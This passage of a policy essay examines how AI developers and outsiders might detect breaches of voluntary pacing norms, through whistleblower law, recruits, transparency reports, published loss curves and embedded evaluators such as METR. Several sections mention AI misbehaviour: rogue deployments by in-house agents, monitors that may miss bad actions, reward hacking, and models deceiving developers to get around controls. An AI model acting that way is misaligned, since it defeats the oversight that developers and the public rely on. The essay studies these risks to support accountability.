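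Sayidali and colleagues criticise the catastrophic threshold as too high, but the second ground, reporting a violation, matters more for broken promises. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework doesn't have to show that anyone might die. If a company wrote a pacing promise into its framework, reports about that promise would probably have the same protection, but they would not if the company made the promise only in an essay or a speech.

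California's AI law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An engineer who noticed mislabelled chip-hours might not qualify, but could perhaps rely on an older statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) points out that this section protects any employee who reports a violation of law to an agency or internally.

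Rivals learn nothing directly from employees' reports under SB 53, which exempts them from public records requests. The Attorney General can demand documents that no journalist or competitor could get, so a report that leads to an investigation may produce very reliable findings. From January 2027 the Attorney General must also publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, but a rival could learn from it only that someone in the industry had reported something. Peers would have a breach they could punish only if the state took public action, and by then the developer responsible might long have had a head start in research.

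The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted, anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time. However, it works through the national laws of EU countries, so it offers little protection to an engineer in San Francisco.

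The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and it went to committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a record from June 2026, lists six cosponsors from both parties but no action since then. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the committee handling the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A draft called the Great American AI Act includes its own version of the protections. As of August 2026 all of these were still proposals.

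Grassley's bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law had been broken. This addresses the "Right to Warn" letter's complaint that existing protections focus on illegal activity. The bill would also prevent companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration, and the amendment would extend its protections to contractors. But a report that a lab broke a compute limit may not qualify, because the danger may not be specific enough. The law would therefore do more to encourage reports of dangerous models than reports of broken agreements between companies.

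Rewards might bring in more reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and Beri and Baker recommend a higher share for AI because insiders give up such lucrative careers. Rewards would also attract weak claims. The commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. The unpaid tips weren't necessarily false, but staff still had to read them. As Beri and Baker note, false tips weaken compliance only if they succeed, and an office with investigators can screen them out better than five rivals exchanging rumours.

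### Resigning with a warning

Some staff publicly explain why they leave. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) adds that he worried about unsafe development practices and people underestimating AI's capabilities.

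Coxon's report was prompt, and he was a named witness who had seen both companies from the inside, which is rare and valuable. Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then supported parts of his account under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

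But Nolan's account contains no broken promise, hidden training run or skipped safeguard, so a rival would have had no breach to punish. Coxon also criticised both companies, so neither could use his post against the other. The post affected public opinion instead. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk, and within days several company leaders were calling for a slowdown.

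Resignations can still point reporters towards a breach. When Jan Leike left OpenAI's safety team in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He didn't say that OpenAI had broken its promise to give the team a fifth of its compute, but Fortune reported this four days later, citing unnamed sources. The report was stronger because Leike, a credible named source, had already described part of the problem in public.

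### What a new recruit can tell a rival

People leave AI companies far more often than they leak. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in May 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, against 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. OpenAI's figure implies that about 18 per cent of staff leave each year. If twenty people there knew a secret and left at that rate, the chance of at least one leaving within a year would be 98 per cent, compared with 89 per cent at Anthropic's rate.

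SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic should therefore know more about these rivals than they know about it. The figures may be out of date, because they predate Meta's recruiting drive of mid-2025. Sam Altman claimed that Meta offered several OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million during that drive.

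California's courts refuse to enforce non-compete clauses, so employees there can easily leave one AI developer for a rival. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley prosper because engineers who changed jobs took know-how with them. Employees who move between AI developers may spread news of breaches in the same way. Beri and Baker cite remarks by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner about the San Francisco rumour mill, and it would be surprising if nobody in such a small circle talked about a breach.

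Employees who change labs can take know-how with them more easily than proof of a breach. An engineer who has learned which experiments work can use that judgement at a new lab without mentioning the old employer. To show that the old employer broke a compute limit, the same engineer would need job logs or figures, which are often trade secrets. US federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect telling a competitor, and breaking a voluntary norm may not violate any law.

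Companies sue when they believe departing staff have taken secrets to a rival. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of that complaint because it contained too little about misconduct by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to amend it. Even an unsuccessful suit gives a company's lawyers good reason to tell recruits to bring nothing from their last job and say nothing about it.

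Recruits' knowledge also goes out of date. Somebody who left Lab A in March can't say whether it kept its promise in June. Outside California, non-compete clauses can lengthen the delay before a recruit joins a rival. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some British staff to clauses of up to a year. Most whistleblowers speak up before they leave. At least 77 per cent of those Beri and Baker studied were still employed when they did so.

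If 18 per cent of the twenty insiders leave each year, a quarter of those join another frontier developer, and one in twenty of these recruits tells the new employer about the breach, the chance that a rival hears of it within a year is about 4 or 5 per cent. That is roughly half the chance of a leak under the 0.5 per cent assumption. The last two inputs are guesses, but the chance would stay low unless recruits were much more likely to talk.

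A lab that learns of a rival's breach may prefer to use the information quietly. Suppose a recruit tells Lab B that Lab A improved its scores by training against its model's written reasoning, which both labs had promised not to do. Accusing Lab A in public would expose the recruit and might invite a trade-secret suit, while copying the method would improve Lab B's own scores. Copying would also remove Lab A's advantage, as matching a secret price cut does in Stigler's cartel, but two labs would then be breaking the norm without the other three knowing about either.

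None of the breaches in the twelve known cases became public because a recruit had told a new employer. That is weak evidence that recruits don't tell new employers about breaches, since a lab that learned of a breach this way and copied it would have strong reason to keep quiet. A lab that wanted the norm to survive could instead suggest that the recruit see an independent lawyer, who can advise on reporting the breach to the Attorney General. The lab would then have to wait for the result like everyone else.

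## What developers disclose about themselves

Rivals can learn a good deal about a developer from the reports it publishes on its own models, safeguards and failures. These reports are often the only public evidence about internal deployment. But developers write the reports themselves, and Amodei conceded in September 2026 that Anthropic still chooses what its reports include and omit.

Developers probably omit facts more often than they lie about them, because omissions are hard to notice and usually legal. Any employee who knows the facts can expose a false statement, and making one may also be illegal in California.

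### What each kind of document shows

A safety framework contains a company's promises. Readers can judge the company against them, but the framework is not evidence that the company keeps them. The company can also rewrite the framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change within 30 days and give their reasons, so rivals can at least see when a company lowers its standard.

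Developers normally publish a system card, also called a model card, when they release a model, but usually not for models they keep in-house. They choose which safety tests to run and which results to report. Outsiders can still compare the card with the developer's safety framework, as The Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

A risk report is broader and can cover models that nobody outside the company has used. In it, the company argues that the risks from its models are acceptable given its safeguards. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic described the unreleased Model 2 and admitted that training had exposed some models' reasoning to grading. Outsiders would have struggled to discover either fact without the report, but they saw only a redacted version of it.

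Incident reports contain the most specific evidence, including dates and actions. However, the company decides what counts as an incident and how far back the account goes. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026 but took another 36 days to disclose that a security alert had gone off in June.

### Scoring what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies one point for each of 100 items they disclose adequately. The items cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

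| Developer | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Scores fell sharply after 2024, partly because the researchers had changed many of the indicators and scored a different set of companies. Some of the earlier rise was also due to a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they invited companies to submit reports, and many disclosed things they hadn't published before. The safest reading of the December 2025 scores is that all five frontier developers in the table withheld more than half of what the researchers asked about. IBM scored 95 in the same edition, so a high score is possible, at least for a company with less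 to lose by revealing its methods.

The index measures openness, not good conduct, so a developer gets the point for publishing a fact even if it is embarrassing.

A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, comes closer to measuring compliance. It covers 16 companies that made eight commitments from July 2023 onwards. The researchers broke the commitments into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent.

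The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so the result doesn't mean that companies broke 47 per cent of their promises. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. All 11 surely had some security, though it may have been poor at some of them. A company with good security would also have scored zero if it disclosed nothing, and companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defences.

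### How much to read into silence

Economists have a classic argument that a company's silence should reveal a bad record. If honest disclosure has no downside for the company with the best record, it will publish that record. The next best then publishes too, so that nobody mistakes it for a worse one, and so on until only the worst stay silent. But disclosure by AI developers can help competitors and thieves, so companies with good records stay silent too.

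Suppose 20 per cent of developers break a norm and never publish the relevant figures, while 40 per cent of those that keep it do publish. Out of 100 developers, the 20 that broke the norm and 48 that kept it would publish nothing. The probability that a silent developer broke the norm is then 29 per cent, not much more than the 20 per cent that rivals would have assumed anyway. If 95 per cent of compliant developers published, that probability would be 83 per cent.

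A missing disclosure is useful evidence only when developers routinely publish that kind of disclosure. Reporters noticed within days that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because developers usually publish one with a public release, but nobody remarks when an internal model has none.

### Reports that the law requires

The law can make some reports routine. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote to follow it closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Under all three, developers are expected to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them, as Maheshwari and colleagues explain.

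| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report about internal use | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | Broadly the same | How they use the model in-house, including to develop other models |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
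| When | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Broadly the same | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with regular updates |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What rivals can read | Frameworks and release reports, with redactions | Broadly the same | Summaries, where the company judges them necessary for safety |

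Rivals learn least about how developers use their own models internally, which is the most important activity for a pacing norm. Developers must publish how they plan to manage the risks of internal use, but they send their assessments of those risks to officials in confidence. California exempts internal-use summaries and incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an annual overview of incidents, but in anonymised form, as with whistleblower reports.

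The deadlines for reporting an incident start only when the developer learns of it. If a break-in goes unnoticed for 90 days, California officials could hear of it as late as 105 days after it happened, and New York officials 93 days after. Better monitoring inside the company would shorten this delay far more than a tighter deadline would.

Many incidents may also fall outside SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", which mostly covers death, injury or catastrophe. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face qualified. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, about 0.01 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter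 of 2026.

Another gap in the American laws is their threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, so the company may not be legally required to produce a release report for many of its best ones. In Europe the threshold is 10²⁵, and a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching it or of knowing that it will. European officials may therefore hear about a training run before it finishes. It is less clear what a company must tell them about a model it never intends to sell.

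The EU code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but they can propose their own way of doing so, which makes their reports harder to compare with those of signatories.

### Proposals for reporting internal use

None of these laws gives much detail on what a report about an internal model should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes four categories of information: what the model can do, what staff use it for, which safeguards apply and who in the company is responsible. It weighs the benefits of each disclosure against the risks, and is meant to inform both public system cards and private reports to regulators.

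Usage is the most valuable of these categories to a rival checking a pacing norm, because it could include the date a model first worked on its successor.

Maheshwari and colleagues offer a single template that would satisfy all three legal systems. To limit the work, they would generally let a developer focus on its most capable or most dangerous internal model. They would mostly keep information about insider threats out of the public summary and send it to regulators in confidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* likewise says that some measurements should be shared only with governments or outside auditors. Its suggested measurements include how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget is spent on capital, such as chips, rather than on staff. A company that had handed most of its research to AI would probably have unusual figures for both, even if it described its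 models modestly.

There are reasonable arguments for restricting access, but peers can't punish a breach based on a report they never see. Regulators could get around this by publishing only a verdict, such as "Lab A kept the waiting period", but none of the three legal regimes requires them to.

### Anthropic's three measures

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. Its stated aim was to narrow the gap between what labs and the public know (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also described its methods so that other developers could produce the same figures.

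A detailed summary on a Korean software forum, 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, sets out the results and what an outsider would need in order to check them:

| Measure | Anthropic's figures | What a check would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of AI research, August 2026 | AI led 26% of the work, and at least collaborated on more than 90%; it did none of it fully autonomously | A common method, and a test of the AI model that does the grading |
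| Oversight of agents, August 2026 | Monitors covered 100% of actions and blocked 0.002%; people reviewed about 50 cases a week | The monitors' success rate on known misbehaviour, and independent attempts to evade them |
| Compute, 13 to 20 July 2026 | Safety work took 6% of AI research compute, and 12% of the part where AI led the work | Published definitions, and a fresh classification of a random sample of jobs |

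The oversight figures show the least about compliance, although they sound the most reassuring. Full coverage means that a monitor checks every action, but the monitor may not recognise a bad one. Monitors blocked one action in 50,000, which could mean that the agents nearly always behaved or that the monitors missed most of their bad actions. Fifty human reviews a week are too few to show which is true, since Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on a single internal platform.

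The 26 per cent figure is more informative because comparing it with a later one could reveal a sharp change. But it depends on how Anthropic distinguishes leading from collaborating, and a rival that defined them differently could report half as much for the same work.

Compute allocation comes closest to a number that peers could enforce. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A limit on compute would need a definition of capabilities research, which Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to provide in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to avoid it, and that experts can mostly agree how to apply. They would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They note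 that counting everything a company does would be the simplest rule, but it would leave no room for extra safety research.

Their definition still excludes compute that serves outside customers, and Lab A disguised its overrun as that kind of compute. If Lab A had to publish its allocation, it would publish the same false label. Requiring publication would be some progress, because it would turn a hidden breach into a false statement that staff could contradict and an auditor could test. But rivals reading the report would still see Lab A as within its limit.

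### OpenAI's curve and a proposed limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which developers usually keep confidential. Loss measures prediction error. If a model gives the correct next token (a piece of text) a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the published figure is the average over a test text. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.

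Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent. The unreleased November model, at 0.732, gave it about 48 per cent.

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they understand their models better and can monitor them better. The essay predicts further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't set a first limit or a start date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling by 0.156 a year since February. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.7 about two and a half months after the November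 model and 0.68 after about four months. Competitors would have very little time to agree on a limit before OpenAI reached it.

Sam Altman backed the idea at once, and others at OpenAI stressed that it wasn't yet a specific proposal. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing data even though doing so hurt the company, and called on Anthropic and Google to do the same.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan disclosed Anthropic's pretraining losses on 4 December. The loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for the unreleased November model, according to 机器之心. An internal model from August had already reached 0.238, so outsiders could now see that Anthropic had almost matched Fable 5.2's loss well before releasing Fable 5.2.

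Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it alone.

Loss does not reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Three successive Sonnet models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. A developer could stay within a loss limit and still improve its models quickly.

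A developer could also easily make its loss look worse than it should, for example by changing how it winds down the learning rate at the end of pretraining or by adding a second training goal. The final product might be just as good, because later training can make up the difference and customers don't buy a model for its loss. To look worse on a broad capability index, a developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its scores. Davidmanheim, a commentator on LessWrong, partly disagrees. His reply to the post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) argues that loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, though a company could trivially sabotage its result on one particular dataset. That exception applies to a common limit, which needs a dataset that everybody knows about.

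Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In the company's automated audits, scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the underlying models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because it covers only four models from one company and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretraining is also risky, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

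Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. A rule combining these measures would be harder to get around, but applying it would take more judgement, so honest observers would more often disagree about whether a lab had broken it.

### Why the two curves don't line up

In mid-2024, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a loss of 0.279, but this gap does not mean that Claude was three times better at predicting text.

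Part of the difference comes from how each company cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. One company's software divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other's into 1,800. The first company reports a loss of 0.75 per token and the second 0.5, so a limit of 0.6 would stop the second company but not the first. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic sooner.

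Differences in tokens can't easily explain a threefold gap, so the test texts or units presumably differ too. OpenAI measured its models on unpublished code from its own systems, and Anthropic doesn't have that code. Code is also more repetitive than novels or news, and a model may be better at code than at prose, or the reverse.

Engineers could fix the token problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They would also need a shared text that no model had seen in training, and keeping it out of training gets harder once several companies hold a copy. Even OpenAI's curve may not be fully consistent. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve doesn't correct for a change in OpenAI's tokens with GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

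For now, each curve is most useful for comparing a company with its own past. This comparison could reveal a sudden acceleration if the company keeps publishing. A lab planning to break a pacing promise could stop publishing, and because only two developers have published so far, its silence wouldn't look very odd.

The exchange was still encouraging, because OpenAI disclosed first, at some competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic answered in kind within twelve days. A month earlier, Anthropic had redacted most of METR's best evidence about Anthropic's research speed. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, had no inside knowledge but strongly suspected that the redactions included loss figures. If so, Anthropic became willing to reveal more after OpenAI had gone first.

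### Sharing behind closed doors

Developers also exchange information privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement's text isn't public, so outsiders don't know what a member must report or how soon.

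The ability to find flaws in the internet's cryptography seems to count as a worrying capability, but Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said whether they told other Forum members that their models have it. The announced categories concern dangers from models and attackers, and don't obviously include whether a member has kept its promises. xAI, which did poorly in both the transparency index and the list of known breaches, wasn't a member when the Forum announced the agreement.

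Competition law limits how much more rivals can tell one another. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging information can be part of such an agreement. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed flooring manufacturers to share average costs and details of past sales without naming customers. In 1969 it ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who told one another the latest prices they had quoted to particular buyers. American authorities later said they would normally not challenge certain exchanges in health care if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined at least five firms. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, so companies are now less sure which exchanges the authorities would challenge.

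Old, averaged and anonymous data are nearly useless for catching a cheat. Suppose five labs agree to limit their research to 100 million chip-hours each. If four labs use exactly that amount and Lab A uses 140 million, the average is 108 million. The others would learn, a quarter late, that somebody had exceeded the limit. To respond, they would need recent figures for Lab A itself, and competition lawyers worry about rivals sharing that kind of detail.

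Sharing security information carries less antitrust risk. In 2014 the American authorities said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and warnings about a new way to defeat safeguards look similar. A joint promise to hold back better models looks more like a cartel's limit on output, even if the motive is safety. Public disclosure is probably safer than a private exchange, because customers and regulators see the same figures as competitors do. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that labs could adopt individually. That may also reduce the risk, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of this kind applies only to agreements. But if each lab adopts the limit only because it expects the others to, a court might still find that they had agreed.

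## What evaluators and auditors see from inside

Rivals can't check most of what a developer publishes about itself, and competition law makes them wary of exchanging the details directly. They could instead rely on an outsider who reads the developer's internal records and reports whether it has kept its word. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar argument. The company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Embedded evaluators have the most access, since they work inside the developer and can see nearly as much as an employee.

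### The terms of entry

In a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to stop.

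METR began a longer assessment at Anthropic in August, and on 15 October Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff. The six can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026.

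| | METR's pilot with four companies | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Access | Best internal models, their raw reasoning, non-public data | Internal data and interviews; employee-like access for six people from October | Work inside the company, on terms that vary by assessor | Up to each contract |
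| Scope | Risks from AI agents at work in-house | The speed-up of AI research, then wider risk assessments | Agreed with each assessor | Whether the company's internal controls work |
| Payment | None to METR | None to METR, apart from free use of AI models | None to METR | The company hires the auditor |
| Publication | One METR report on all four companies | METR publishes | Each assessor publishes independently | Reports go to a committee of the board |
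| Delay | None, but companies saw a draft a week ahead | None announced | OpenAI can request it | Up to each contract |
| Redaction | Companies could remove or disguise non-public information | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Up to each contract |
| Veto | None over the report, but a company could leave silently | None | None announced | Up to each contract |

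A serious weakness of the pilot was that a company could withdraw without METR telling anyone, though all four stayed to the end. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were hard to defend and marginal to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This is understandable because METR needs companies to invite it back, but a rival deciding whom to trust would want those comparisons.

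Critics say OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman pledged in September. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, recall that he backed independent evaluators with employee-like access. The criticism seems fair, because an assessor with an agreed scope can't follow evidence that leads outside it. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the same problem when OpenAI chose a review period that began after its staff had seen the first warnings. Still, four organisations with different skills may notice things METR alone would miss. Goodfire, for instance, studies models' internal workings.

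### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed inside evidence so far concerns the speed of Anthropic's research. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

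Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR placed unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, using the date when most Anthropic employees could first use each model. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

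Adding other developers' models brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Internal data on unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that somebody who looked only at public models could attribute the rise to one jump with Claude Mythos and see no other change of pace. A rival that watched only Anthropic's releases might reasonably have concluded that nothing much had changed.

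METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this could be consistent with capabilities advancing only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In Cotra's argument, capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for capabilities to advance twice as fast. Finding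 better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is fixed, output grows only with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy improvements sooner, which might raise the requirement to about ten times as much.

Two honest insiders using different measures could describe the same company as "12 times faster" and "twice as fast". A norm against excessive acceleration would therefore need to specify the measure.

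### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also missing.

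METR had the right to tell readers when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. His argument is hard to dismiss, because if an assessment is meant to help slow a race, publishing details that speed up other labs would defeat its purpose.

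The risk of theft is another reason to limit what evaluators hold or publish, since an evaluator with secrets from several frontier developers is an obvious target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that it had had two security incidents earlier that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly reachable systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

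METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny gives no reason, and Anthropic may well have had an ordinary one.

Rivals who hear about a cancelled check can still learn something from it. Suppose 20 per cent of labs are breaking a compute limit and half of those would cancel a check, while 10 per cent of compliant labs would cancel because of cost or confidentiality. A cancellation then raises the chance that a lab is breaking the limit from 20 to 56 per cent. If compliant labs cancel as often as the others, rivals learn nothing from a cancellation. But under the pilot's terms, a company could have ended its whole assessment without rivals learning that there had been one.

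### Two versions of one risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it wrote in private. Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

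Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic could defend the public sentence as literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

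Outsiders waited 83 days for this correction. Nothing in the public text looked wrong, so they would probably never have received it if nobody had read both versions.

### Could a rival rely on the verdict?

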